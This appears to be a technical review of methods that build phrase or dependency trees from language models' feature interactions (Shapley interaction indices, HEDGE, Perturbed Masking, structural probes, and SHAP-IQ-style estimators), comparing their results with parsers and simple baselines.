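The strongest pair in the phrase is *not–good*, at −2.7, but the algorithm excludes it because *very* separates the two words. If the algorithm could merge non-adjacent words, it would merge *not* and *good* first, giving the tree [[not good] very]. The unrestricted scores identify the two dependency links to *good*, and the adjacency rule turns those links into a phrase.

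Part of the phrase structure comes from the rule that only neighbours can be merged. This rule makes every group in the tree an unbroken stretch of words, as nearly all English phrases are. Ten words have 34,459,425 possible binary trees, of which only 4,862 keep every group unbroken. The interaction scores determine which of those 4,862 trees is built.

Zhang and colleagues expected distant units to interact little and tested this on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At each of the first five merges, they checked whether any pair of non-adjacent units had a higher ratio than the merged pair. For BERT, this never happened in the first three merges and happened in 3 per cent of cases in the fourth and fifth. For an LSTM, the rate peaked at 19 per cent on the third merge.

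The check is more lenient than it looks. For a distant pair, the total includes the interactions with up to four neighbouring units, compared with two for an adjacent pair, and a larger total lowers the ratio. In *not very good*, the ratio is 0.35 for *not–good* and 0.37 for *very–good*, so the check would count merging *very* and *good* as correct even though the *not–good* interaction is twice as strong. As defined in words, the total covers all the interactions of both units. Under that definition, *not–good* would have the higher ratio, at 0.35 compared with 0.21 for *very–good*.

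Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, tested the restriction, which they call the connecting rule, by building trees from a BERT classifier with and without it. They score two groups by how much removing one changes the other's attribution. If a group's attribution is the drop in output when it is removed, the score is twice the absolute second difference with all other words present. The score is then 4.8 for *not–good* and 3.2 for *very–good*, so without the rule their method would merge *not* and *good* first.

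To compare the two kinds of tree, Ju and colleagues replaced the words each tree ranked as most important with padding and measured the drop in the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with the unrestricted trees, both on SST-2 and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, this is because the words that matter together can be in different sentences and so can't be neighbours. One example depends on *has a* in one sentence and *available* in the other. An earlier version of the work, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), warns that the rule of joining only neighbours may make an explanation less faithful to the model's decision process.

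The test measures how well the groups find important words, which isn't quite the same as whether the model uses those groups. But both versions are scored on the same test, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rule leaves out something real.

### Five networks and two tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, ELMo (an earlier language model built from LSTMs), a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a Transformer for sentiment on SST-2 and acceptability on CoLA. The CNN applies small filters to short stretches of text. To remove a word, the researchers replaced it with a padding vector.

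The Shapley values were estimated by sampling and stabilized after about 1,000 samples. For sentences of up to ten words, the exact benefits could also be computed, and estimates from more than 1,000 samples came close to them. Estimates for BERT had larger errors than those for the other networks and needed more samples.

Accurate benefits don't guarantee a correct tree, so the researchers also built 2,048 small logical functions, each with 11 on/off inputs in known groups. Half of the functions use AND within groups and OR between them, and the other half do the reverse.

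| Method | Recall, AND inside OR | Recall, OR inside AND |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 96.60 | 98.94 |
| Largest SHAP interaction | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| Largest absolute SHAP interaction | 61.27 | 61.22 |
| HEDGE | 99.80 | 0.00 |

Recall is the percentage of the true groups that appear in the tree. SHAP interaction values are a version of SII. The zeros occur because two inputs joined by OR have a negative second difference, so a method that selects the largest signed score never merges them. Using absolute values fixes part of this problem, and the ratio apparently fixes much of the rest.

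This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a simple nested structure, but probably not that it can recover one with gaps within groups. Zhang and colleagues built 1,024 functions of each type, which is exactly the number of ways to cut a row of 11 items into consecutive groups. The items in each true group were therefore presumably always neighbours, so the adjacency rule could only help.

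The trees for real sentences differed by task. In sentiment classification, most networks merged words with opposite sentiment early. In one example, the network joined *inconsistent* to *emotional*, which turned the normally positive *emotional* negative, and then joined the pair to *a wildly*. This explains the prediction well, but the tree doesn't match the grammar, because *wildly* modifies *inconsistent*. On CoLA, BERT usually built noun phrases first and attached the subject almost last, as a grammarian might. ELMo and the LSTM built small groups that included both grammatical phrases, such as *the earth*, and other word pairs, such as *vacation in*.

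### The comparison with a parser

Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with syntax by parsing the same sentences with the Berkeley Neural Parser and measuring the overlap by unlabelled F1. This score combines the share of the tree's phrases that the parser also found with the share of the parser's phrases that the tree contains, and it is 100 when the two sets of phrases are identical. The interaction trees always split phrases in two, while a parser's phrase may have three or more parts, so a score of 100 is usually impossible.

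| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.06 | 17.67 |
| ELMo | 15.38 | 16.72 |
| CNN | 15.19 | 11.69 |
| LSTM | 12.65 | 29.06 |
| Transformer | 3.45 | 23.49 |
| Random tree | 15.12 | 16.32 |
| Left-branching tree | 2.68 | 12.27 |
| Right-branching tree | 60.46 | 47.35 |

The last row gives the score for right-branching trees, the natural baseline for trees built by masking two tokens at a time. A right-branching tree groups each word with everything after it, whatever the words are: [the [waiter [brought [cold soup]]]]. This tree leaves out *the waiter* but includes *cold soup* and *brought cold soup*, two of the three phrases inside that sentence, because English tends to put longer material last. On both tasks, every network scores at least 18 points below this baseline.

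BERT's trees on CoLA get an F1 of 36, more than twice the random score, so its interactions are at least somewhat related to phrases. The trees may also contain many subject phrases such as *the waiter*, which a right-branching tree must miss. The remark about noun phrases coming first hints at this, and scoring subject phrases separately would show whether it is true. The published F1 alone gives no reason to prefer BERT's trees to right-branching ones, which are built without using the words.

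The Transformer scores 3.45 on CoLA, close to the left-branching score, which fits the observation that its trees joined units in sequence. On SST-2 it scores 23.49, above BERT. These differences suggest that the trees depend heavily on the network's training task, though the sentences also differ between tasks. As in the dependency test on CoLA, the scores can reflect only the grammar that affects the output, and judging sentiment may require little grammar.

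Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interactions in these networks are "not quite related to the syntactic structure". That seems fair for sentiment but a little too strong for BERT on CoLA. In both cases, a low score could also come from the padding vector or from the greedy merging, where an early mistake constrains every later step.

### HEDGE cuts from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that builds the tree from the top down. HEDGE starts with the whole text, cuts it where the two sides interact least, and keeps cutting until only single words remain. Every piece is an unbroken stretch of text.

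HEDGE scores a cut by applying SII to the pieces on either side, treating each as one player. Averaging over all sets of the other pieces would take too long, so HEDGE uses only the two nearest pieces. It replaces the rest of the text with the padding token.

Top-down cutting is meant to reduce errors. Interaction scores are harder to estimate at the bottom of a tree, where there are many small units, and a bottom-up method carries its early mistakes upward. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an LSTM applied to *a waste of good performance*. Bottom-up merging joins *waste* and *good* only in the last step, whereas HEDGE, a top-down method, finds *waste of good* partway down the tree.

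In one review, HEDGE highlights *waste of good*, which isn't a phrase because *good* belongs with *performance*. In another, it highlights *not a bad* without the noun that follows. Both groups make sense as units of sentiment, but they show that adjacent words can interact strongly without forming a constituent.

The invented example turns out differently under HEDGE. The model gives *not very good* a negative score, so the predicted class is "negative", and HEDGE works with that class's output. Taking the score with its sign reversed, the interaction across the cut between *not* and *very good* is 2.4. Across the cut between *not very* and *good* it is 1.4, because there the effect of *very* on *good* cancels part of the effect of *not*. HEDGE cuts at the weaker point, and the tree is [[not very] good]. (Turning the scores into probabilities first gives the same cut.)

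Merging produces the tree [not [very good]], while cutting produces [[not very] good] from the same eight outputs. The two methods summarise the same interactions by different rules, so whether the tree agrees with the grammar depends on the rule.

Chen and colleagues report no comparison between HEDGE's trees and parsers' trees. They tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a CNN and BERT, mainly by deleting the words it ranked highest, and HEDGE beat the other methods on both review datasets. That test uses the scores of single words, so it hardly tests the tree. They also showed nine people the top-scoring phrases from 100 reviews and asked them to guess the LSTM's predictions. The guesses were right 89 per cent of the time with HEDGE and 85 per cent with the next best method, LIME, which scores single words. For predictions by BERT, the most accurate of the three classifiers, HEDGE's figure fell to 75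 per cent.

A third measure, the cohesion score, comes closer to testing the groups. It moves the words of the most important group to random places in the sentence. If the words work as a unit, the probability of the predicted class should fall. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare their trees with HEDGE on SST-2, and their trees scored higher for all five networks, though for BERT the scores were close, at 0.037 and 0.033. Chen and colleagues had reported 0.124 for HEDGE with BERT on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented HEDGE and trained their own networks, which evidently affected the score far more than the choice of method did.

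### When the parse is an input

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) takes its constituency tree from a parser, so it doesn't have to find one. It runs the model once for each phrase in the tree, keeping only the words of that phrase. It then uses least squares to find word scores whose sums over each phrase are as close as possible to the model's outputs. Using every subset of words instead of the phrases would give the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally. The interaction at a phrase is how much the word scores shift when that phrase is added to the fit. If the model simply adds up word scores, they don't shift, so every phrase has an interaction of zero.

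Chen and Jordan used this method to compare a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on film and restaurant reviews. They correlated each network's word scores with the coefficients of a bag-of-words model, which is purely additive. On SST the correlation was 0.591 for the CNN, 0.580 for the LSTM and 0.465 for BERT. BERT also had the lowest correlation on the other two datasets, so of the three it departs furthest from an additive model.

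Chen and Jordan then looked at words that signal a contrast or reversal. The phrase in which *but* joins its two sides scored 2.1 times as high as an average node for BERT on SST, and 3.4 times as high on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. In *Funny but perilously slight*, BERT's strongest interaction was the one that joins *funny* to the rest. The result for *not* was more awkward. On SST, its parent phrase scored 1.7 times the average for BERT, but the word alone scored 4.4 times the average, as if *not* were a negative word. They suspect this is because *not* occurs more often in one class of review than in the other.

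*While* can mean "whereas" or "during the time that". In three Yelp reviews, BERT's score for the phrase around *while* was 2.17 times the average where the word marked a contrast and below 0.1 times the average in the two uses about time. Chen and Jordan write that the pattern also holds for the CNN and the LSTM, but they report an LSTM score of 1.76 times the average for one of the uses about time. Three reviews are also too few to establish a general pattern.

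The finding about *but* is plausible and useful, since a model that ignored the contrast would probably misclassify the review. But it can't show that BERT groups the words on each side of *but* into phrases, because the parser had already grouped them before BERT processed the sentence. LS-Tree would find an interaction at every phrase even in a model that used no grammar and simply output the square of the number of words it received, because two words would give 4 together but only 1 each separately.

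For *not very good* with the correct tree, [not [very good]], LS-Tree gives an interaction of 0.47 for *very good* and 0.86 for the whole phrase. With the wrong tree, [[not very] good], it gives 0 for *not very* and 0.58 for the whole phrase. The second result doesn't reveal that the tree is wrong unless it is compared with the first. LS-Tree could become a test of structure if the analysis were repeated with random trees over the same sentences, to see whether the real parse captures more interaction. Phrases would have to be matched for length, since a node that joins two clauses with *but* covers more words than the average node.

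*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) takes a similar approach with dependency trees to explain which words led an autoregressive model to its next token. It scores single words, as the Shapley value does, but restricts the sets of words to which a word can be added. The spaCy dependency tree has levels, with the main verb at the top, and an allowed set contains every word above some level plus any selection of words from that level.

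In *The waiter brought cold soup*, *brought* is on the first level, *waiter* and *soup* are on the second, and *the* and *cold* are on the third. *Cold* can join only 6 of the 16 possible sets of other words. For instance, it never joins *soup* without *brought*, so a joint effect of *cold* and *soup* can appear only when *brought* is also present.

Amara and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They kept only the half of the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens changed, where a smaller change is better. For Mistral 7B on a dataset of general statements, the change was 0.638 with SyntaxShap and 0.711 with random rankings. For GPT-2 on the same dataset, the change was 0.350 with SyntaxShap, which was worse than 0.283 with ordinary sampled Shapley values and 0.257 with removing one word at a time.

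SyntaxShap's good result for Mistral is hard to interpret. Sampled Shapley values and single-word removal, the best methods for GPT-2, did worse than random rankings for Mistral on all three datasets, so something in the setup may have disadvantaged them. A better score for SyntaxShap also wouldn't establish that Mistral uses the dependency tree, because none of the competing methods uses a scrambled tree. The gain could come from favouring the main verb or from averaging over fewer fragments. Amara and colleagues also point out that the method depends on a correct parse.

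Newer methods combine the two approaches. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets distant words merge, not only adjacent ones, but its merging score includes a syntactic term trained on dependency trees. If one of its trees resembled a parse, nobody could tell how much of the resemblance came from BERT's behaviour and how much from that training.

### Faithful trees that don't look like grammar

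Zhang and colleagues respond to the low F1 scores by arguing that a person's understanding of how words combine need not match the interactions in a network, so human annotations can't serve as the correct answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes the underlying distinction between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reasons. Confusing the two is dangerous because a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst kind.

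The results of Amara and colleagues seem to support this. In 22 sentences with a negation, Mistral continued as though the negation weren't there, as in *A father is not a father*. One would expect the negation to matter little to such a prediction, yet SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in more than 80 per cent of the cases. Amara and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral reasons differently from people. It could equally mean that SyntaxShap is wrong about these sentences, despite its good average on the faithfulness measures.

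I think the reply is correct that a tree with an F1 of 18 may accurately describe how BERT judges sentiment. But by the same reasoning, a high F1 is not evidence that a tree describes the model, because a right-branching tree scores 60 without describing any model. Agreement with a parser is evidence about constituency only after other evidence has shown that the trees are faithful to the model. For real sentences, that other evidence is still weak, consisting of accurate Shapley estimates and a small lead in cohesion.

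In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) first look for the tree that best fits the model's own computation, then compare it with grammar. This order is better because, as they point out, a method that needs the correct parse would overlook a model that is tree-structured by some other notion of syntax. Their method uses no interaction scores. If a model builds a sentence from its phrases, its internal representation of a phrase should stay much the same when the words outside the phrase are hidden. So they search for the binary tree whose phrase representations change least.

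Murty and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn sentences or commands into logical forms or other outputs. Seven of the eight models became more tree-like during training, and on two of the three datasets the trees moved towards the correct parses. Training only to predict masked words, with the small amounts of data they had, did not move the trees towards the correct parses. A little of the structure comes from outside the models, because the method only allows trees made of unbroken stretches of words, and one setting, the layer up to which a phrase still has access to its context, was chosen by how well the trees matched the correct parses.

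Behavioural evidence from later models seems to support phrase structure more strongly. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, gave ChatGPT and human participants a single example of a sentence with some words deleted, such as *She had an idea* shortened to *she had*, and asked them to treat a new sentence the same way. Both tended to delete a complete phrase, and did so much more often than if they had deleted random stretches of words. An LSTM given only the words and their positions needed about 50 examples to do as well. Liu and colleagues used the deletions made under many different examples to reconstruct whole trees, which resemble those drawn by linguists.

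The example always removed a complete phrase, which makes an answer in phrases more likely, and the result doesn't show how ChatGPT computes that answer. On matched sentences, ChatGPT deleted a complete phrase 87 per cent of the time in English but only 43 per cent in Chinese, where people did so 97 per cent of the time. Still, a model can evidently respond to phrases when a task calls for them, so the poor match between interaction trees and parses in a sentiment classifier is weak evidence that language models have no phrase structure.

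## Two-token masking compared with simple parsing baselines

A sentiment classifier can ignore most of a sentence's grammar, but grammar is more useful for predicting a missing word. BERT's original task, filling in masked words, may therefore be a fairer setting in which to look for syntax trees. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this setting to score pairs of tokens without Shapley averaging, and its score takes far less computation than SII or STII. If SII and STII recover no more grammar than this score does, the extra computation is hard to justify for that purpose.

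To find the impact of word j on word i, they mask word i and record the vector that BERT computes at its position. They then mask word j as well and measure how far the vector at position i moves:

f(i, j) = d( H(x∖{i})ᵢ , H(x∖{i, j})ᵢ ).

Here x∖{i} is the sentence with word i masked, H(…)ᵢ is BERT's vector at position i, and d is the Euclidean distance between two vectors. For *cold* and *soup* in *The waiter brought cold soup*, BERT first computes a vector for the gap in *The waiter brought cold ___*, then another for the same gap with *cold* masked too. In the Prob variant, d is the drop in the probability of the correct word.

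For a sentence of n tokens, two-token masking takes n runs with one token masked and n(n − 1)/2 runs with two masked. Each pair needs only one run because that run gives the vectors for both directions. A 20-token sentence therefore takes 210 runs, compared with 1,048,576 for exact SII.

### One context, two terms

SII averages a pair's interaction over every subset of the other words, whereas Perturbed Masking measures it only with all the other words present. Perturbed Masking therefore keeps the input close to BERT's training data, since two masks in a 20-word sentence are fewer than were usually used in training. But a single context can hide a relation. In *these two old dogs*, both *these* and *two* signal a plural noun, so masking only one of them may barely change the vector at *dogs*.

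Perturbed Masking also measures the change in an internal vector instead of an output, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one number to explain. But the vector may change in ways that don't affect BERT's prediction.

The subtraction in two-token masking has two terms, while a second difference has four. With a fixed output, such as the sentiment score of *not very good*, the subtraction would not measure an interaction. Once *good* is gone, removing *not* changes the score from −1 to 0, which is the effect of *not* alone. The impact concerns a pair only because the vector at position i is BERT's prediction of word i. It is also directional, so *cold* can affect *soup* more than the reverse.

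### From impacts to trees

Suppose that in *brought cold soup* the impacts are 5 for *cold–soup*, 4 for *brought–soup* and 1 for *brought–cold*, the same in both directions. An algorithm then looks for the dependency tree whose links have the largest total impact. With *brought* as the root, that tree links *soup* to *brought* and *cold* to *soup*, for a total of 9. Wu and colleagues use Eisner's algorithm, which excludes trees with crossing links, and the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which allows them. They give every method, including the baselines, the correct root.

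To build a constituency tree, the method cuts the sentence where the average impact is large within each side and small between the sides. Cutting after *brought* gives an average impact of 5 within *cold soup* and 2.5 across the cut. Cutting after *cold* gives 1 within *brought cold* and 4.5 across the cut, so the method cuts after *brought*.

The cutting procedure has some English grammar built in. Each cut also joins the word after it to everything further right in that stretch, so one cut before *brought* turns *The waiter brought cold soup* into the complete correct tree, [[the waiter] [brought [cold soup]]]. Wu and colleagues added this rightward bias to match the earlier parsers they compared with.

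### A small lead over the chain

The simplest dependency baseline is a chain. A right-chain makes each word depend on the next word, and a left-chain makes it depend on the previous one. The table gives the percentage of words assigned the correct head on WSJ10 (7,422 newspaper sentences of up to ten words) and PUD (1,000 English sentences).

| Method | WSJ10 | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Eisner, vector distance | 58.6 | 41.7 |
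| Eisner, probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Chu-Liu/Edmonds, vector distance | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Right-chain | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Left-chain | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights, Eisner | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The best version of two-token masking beats the right-chain baseline by 9.1 points on WSJ10 and 6.7 on PUD. The other two versions fall slightly below the baseline on PUD. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations they recovered are mostly simple and local.

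The method's lead over the chain baseline grows when the direction of dependencies is ignored, with the best version scoring 52.1 on PUD and the chain 39.9. Some of the apparent errors come from the treebank's treatment of prepositions, which makes *Sunday* the head of *on Sunday*, whereas the method's parse has *on* as the head.

On the same PUD sentences, Hoover and colleagues' trees scored 43 per cent, barely above the 42 per cent for linking neighbouring words. They mask the same pairs of words but use the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and they used a multilingual BERT for this test. The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement. In Wu and colleagues' results, replacing vector distance with probability lowers the PUD score by 7.6 points, more than their method's lead over the right-chain. Across ten languages, Hoover and colleagues' trees beat linking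 neighbours in English, French, German and Spanish, tied in Czech and Russian, and lost in Chinese, Korean, Polish and Turkish.

For phrases, the baseline is the right-branching tree, which the interaction trees built from classifiers failed to match. Two-token masking scores slightly higher than this baseline, with an F1 of 58.0 against 56.7 on WSJ10 and 42.1 against 39.8 on the standard Penn Treebank test set. Removing the method's built-in bias toward right-branching trees lowers its Penn Treebank score by 0.9 points, which leaves it 1.4 points above the baseline.

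That narrow lead combines a large gain on some phrases with large losses on others. The figures are the percentages of each type that the trees recovered on the Penn Treebank test set:

| Type of phrase | From BERT | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 44.6 | 25.0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| Verb phrase | 47.0 | 71.8 |
| Clause | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Subordinate clause | 51.9 | 68.8 |

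The method stays ahead overall because it does better on noun phrases, which make up 38.5 per cent of all the phrases. This gain is hard to attribute to a right-branching bias, since a right-branching tree misses most noun phrases at the start of a sentence. The result for subordinate clauses is less impressive than Wu and colleagues suggest. They point out that BERT finds more than three times as many as ON-LSTM, a language model designed to represent nested phrases, but always branching right finds even more.

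The method also does worse than a simple baseline on whole documents. When Wu and colleagues masked entire clauses to find out which ones depend on which, the best trees got 34.4 per cent of the links right, while linking each clause to the previous one got 41.5 per cent right.

### Chance is a weak opponent

On WSJ10, the best version of Perturbed Masking scores 41.7 points higher than BERT with random weights but only 9.1 points higher than the right-chain. The right-chain, a rule that ignores the words, achieves nearly four-fifths of the gain over random weights, so the comparison with random weights alone would make the evidence of syntax look stronger than it is. The average relative ranks on CoLA have only this weaker kind of comparison.

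Scoring a tree is also stricter than scoring a ranking. A head ranked second among a word's ten partners earns most of the credit under ARR, but a tree that omits the link to that head gets no credit for it.

Hoover and colleagues also split their tree scores on newspaper text by link length. BERT-base's trees recovered 72 per cent of the true links between neighbouring words but only 21 per cent of the longer ones. Of the longer links in BERT-base's trees, 27 per cent were correct, compared with 8 per cent in random trees. The scores therefore contain some information about grammar beyond adjacency, although this split groups links of two words with links of ten. BERT-large recovered only 13 per cent of the longer links, even though its overall score was slightly higher than BERT-base's.

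However, a low tree score is weak evidence that a model lacks syntax. Hoover and colleagues also tested an ON-LSTM given extra training to reconstruct syntax trees. Its pair scores matched 45 per cent of the links, against 44 per cent for both an ordinary LSTM and an ON-LSTM without that training. Either the extra training changed very little in how the model predicts words, or pair scores of this kind can't detect the change.

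Wu and colleagues defend their own modest results in a similar way. They argue that the scores are a lower bound on the syntax in BERT, because nothing in their method pushes the trees towards human grammar. That seems right, but a lower bound close to the score of a chain isn't very informative.

### BERT's trees put to work

BERT's trees might still be useful even if BERT organises sentences in its own way. Wu and colleagues tested this on reviews that express different opinions about different items, such as one that calls a restaurant's fajitas terrible and its salads great. The classifier has to judge the opinion about one item, and it gives more weight to words near that item in a tree. The researchers compared trees drawn from BERT with trees from spaCy's parser and reported the average accuracy over five runs.

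| Source of closeness | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy's trees | 76.08 | 80.98 |
| BERT's trees | 75.99 | 81.21 |
| Distance in the text, no tree | 75.23 | 81.12 |
| Chain | 74.39 | 80.82 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT's trees are as useful as the parser's, or slightly better. The scores support this, but the task hardly distinguishes good trees from bad ones. All four restaurant scores lie within 0.4 points of each other, and the parser's trees do slightly worse there than no tree at all. The laptop reviews are more informative, since both kinds of tree beat the chain by at least 1.6 points. However, the algorithm was also set to favor short links in this experiment, so the trees did not depend on BERT's impacts alone.

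### A probe trained on parses

The structural probe gets much higher scores by learning from parsed sentences. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a linear transformation of a model's word vectors so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors approximates the number of dependency links between the words. Connecting the closest words then gives a tree. With BERT-large, these trees contained 82.5 per cent of the correct links, ignoring direction, compared with 48.9 per cent for a chain linking each word to the next. Part of this lead comes from the probe's training, because the same probe reached 59.8 per cent on a network whose contextual layer had random weights. The remaining gap of nearly 23 points is strong evidence that BERT's vectors contain information about syntax, but not that BERT uses it. Hewitt similarly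 acknowledges in the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe can show only that its own method can extract the information. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that, across 32 open-weight models, the syntactic features identified by probes did not predict how well the models did on tests of English grammar.

### Mixing inside the network

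Value zeroing measures how much one token contributes to another inside a single layer. A transformer layer mixes tokens by adding up their value vectors, weighted by attention. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) set one token's value vector to zero, leave the attention weights alone, and measure how much another token's output from the layer changes. They object to removing the token itself because that also changes the attention weights, and so changes how the network mixes the remaining words. The objection applies to Perturbed Masking and to every Shapley score computed by masking. They tested value zeroing on sentences such as *The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne*, with *do* masked, where only *pictures* shows that the verb must be plural. Value zeroing identified such words better than the other single-layer measures of mixing, while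 raw attention weights did worse than random scores. To check faithfulness, they combined the scores across layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.26 for BERT and 0.31 after extra training on the task, higher than for any other method they tried but still low. A word that mixes strongly into another may therefore have little influence on the model's answer.

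### Trees from newer models

The parsing scores for BERT are now mainly of historical interest because models have grown so much since 2020. Recent models can write out a parse when asked. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025), for example, gives a model five annotated sentences and asks for the next tree in brackets. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the ability to parse on request is not evidence that a model parses when it reads ordinary text.

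One method rebuilds trees from the words a model deletes, without a probe or access to the network. For ChatGPT, the best tree for each sentence accounted for about 80 per cent of the deletions, and the trees overlapped with linguists' trees more than chance would predict. A right-branching baseline would be a harder test than chance, particularly in English, where the rebuilt trees lean further to the right than in Chinese. In the paper's example, the best tree for *John found the cat* is [John [found [the cat]]], which is the same tree that always branching right would produce.

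Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, build trees directly from the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer, they link every token to the earlier token whose vector is closest. They then measure what share of the tree's connected four-token pieces cover an unbroken stretch of text. This share rises up to the middle layers and falls after them. Shuffling the input lowers it, so it depends on natural word order and not only on position. In checkpoints of a third model, OLMo2 7B, short unbroken pieces appeared earlier in training than long ones.

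These results would fit a model whose middle layers group words into phrases, but they would also fit one whose middle layers make each token resemble its neighbour, because a plain chain gets a perfect score on this measure. Scoring both the trees and the chain against a treebank would help distinguish these explanations.

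## What exact scores cost and what approximation does to them

An exact SII or STII score for one pair of tokens depends on the model's output for every subset of the input's n tokens. The pair has 2^(n − 2) contexts and each context requires four outputs, so the score takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. The scores of all the other pairs can be computed from the same runs, but each extra token doubles the number of runs.

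| Tokens | Pairs | Runs for group ablation | Runs for exact SII or STII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 46 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 91 | 92 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 190 | 191 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 436 | about 1.1 billion |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,226 | about 10¹⁵ |

In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) timed several ways of estimating SII for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on a laptop. Their timings work out at 56 to 79 model runs a second. At that speed, exact scores take about four minutes for a 14-token sentence, about four hours for 20 tokens and about half a million years for 50. With a thousand times more computing power, one could score only ten more tokens in the same time.

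This arithmetic largely determines which sentences researchers study. Jumelet and Zuidema used no CoLA sentences longer than 14 tokens. Zhang and colleagues computed exact benefits only for sentences of up to ten words, and Singhvi and colleagues cut their texts to 20 tokens and still had to estimate. In short sentences, a larger share of dependencies join neighbouring words, which makes it harder to tell the effect of grammar from that of nearness. The sentences whose exact scores take the least computation are therefore the ones where this is hardest, and a study of long dependencies almost has to rely on approximation.

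### Permutation sampling

The oldest approximation follows the definitions directly. For SII, it shuffles the tokens and computes the second difference of each pair that lands side by side, with the tokens before the pair present and the tokens after it removed. It then averages each pair's values over many shuffles. In the order *very, not, good*, the pair *not–good* gets −2.4 and *not–very* gets 0. This shuffle gives no value for *very–good* because those tokens aren't side by side.

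*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) counts four runs for each pair of tokens that are adjacent in a shuffle. With 14 tokens, one shuffle takes 52 runs and updates 13 of the 91 pairs, so each pair gets a new value once every 364 runs on average. For STII, each shuffle gives every pair a value but takes 364 runs, so the number of runs per value is the same. A program that stored and reused outputs would need fewer runs. At 20 tokens, one STII shuffle takes 760 runs and evaluates each pair in only one of its 262,144 contexts.

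### Using every run for every pair

SHAP-IQ avoids this waste by rewriting each SII or STII score as a weighted sum of the model's outputs over all subsets. An output's weight in a pair's score is positive if the subset contains both tokens or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. Every run can therefore be used to estimate every pair's score. In the invented example, the model outputs −1 for *not very*, and SII gives this output a weight of +½ for *not–very* and −½ for each of the other two pairs. The run contributes −0.5 to the score for *not–very* and +0.5 to each of the others.

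The method first evaluates the smallest and largest subsets, because there are few of them. With 14 tokens, only 212 subsets keep at most two tokens or remove at most two. It draws the rest at random, divides each contribution by the probability of drawing that subset, and averages. The estimates are right on average, and the spread of the sampled contributions gives an error estimate for each score. If K is the number of samples and σ² the variance of one sampled contribution, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²). The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

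Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 tokens each, short enough to compute the exact scores for comparison. It estimated both SII and STII much more accurately than permutation sampling did. When they plotted interactions of up to four tokens, they got even more accurate results by leaving out the random samples and keeping only the exhaustive part. This kind of estimate has no sampling noise, but it has a fixed error that repeating the computation would not reveal.

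*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise by averaging outputs in groups. For each pair of tokens, it groups subsets by how many other tokens they contain and by whether they contain both tokens of the pair, only the first, only the second or neither. A pair in a 14-token input has 52 such groups. Each run belongs to one group for every pair, so it updates one average for each of the 91 pairs. The method combines the group averages using the weights of the chosen index. It works best when outputs within a group are similar. Grouping by size should help, because a text with two words left probably differs more from a text with twelve than from another text with two.

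KernelSHAP-IQ estimates pair scores by regression. It first estimates the Shapley values by finding the single-token values whose sums best fit the sampled outputs, then fits pair scores to the remaining error. It predicts the output for a subset by adding the Shapley values of its tokens and subtracting half the SII score of every pair with exactly one token in the subset. For *good* alone, the prediction is 1.2 − ½(−2.7 + 1.3) = 1.9, close to the model's output of 2. With the exact scores, the predictions for all six partial phrases in the example are off by 0.1 because of the joint effect of all three words. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for inputs of at least four tokens, the pair scores that solve this regression over all subsets are exactly the SII scores.

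### How large the errors are

The fairest comparison is the number of runs each method needs to reach a given error. For the pairwise SII scores of DistilBERT on a 14-token input, with outputs between −1 and 1, Fumagalli and colleagues report these averages over ten repetitions:

| Method | Runs for a mean squared error of 0.001 | Runs for 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| SVARM-IQ | 2,800 | 4,000 |
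| SHAP-IQ | 5,500 | 7,200 |
| Permutation sampling | more than 16,384 | more than 16,384 |

Permutation sampling is a poor choice here, because exact scores would take fewer runs. The two best methods reach the first error level with 17 per cent of the runs that exact scores need. This reduction is useful but not dramatic, and it should grow with input length, because the number of subsets doubles with each added token.

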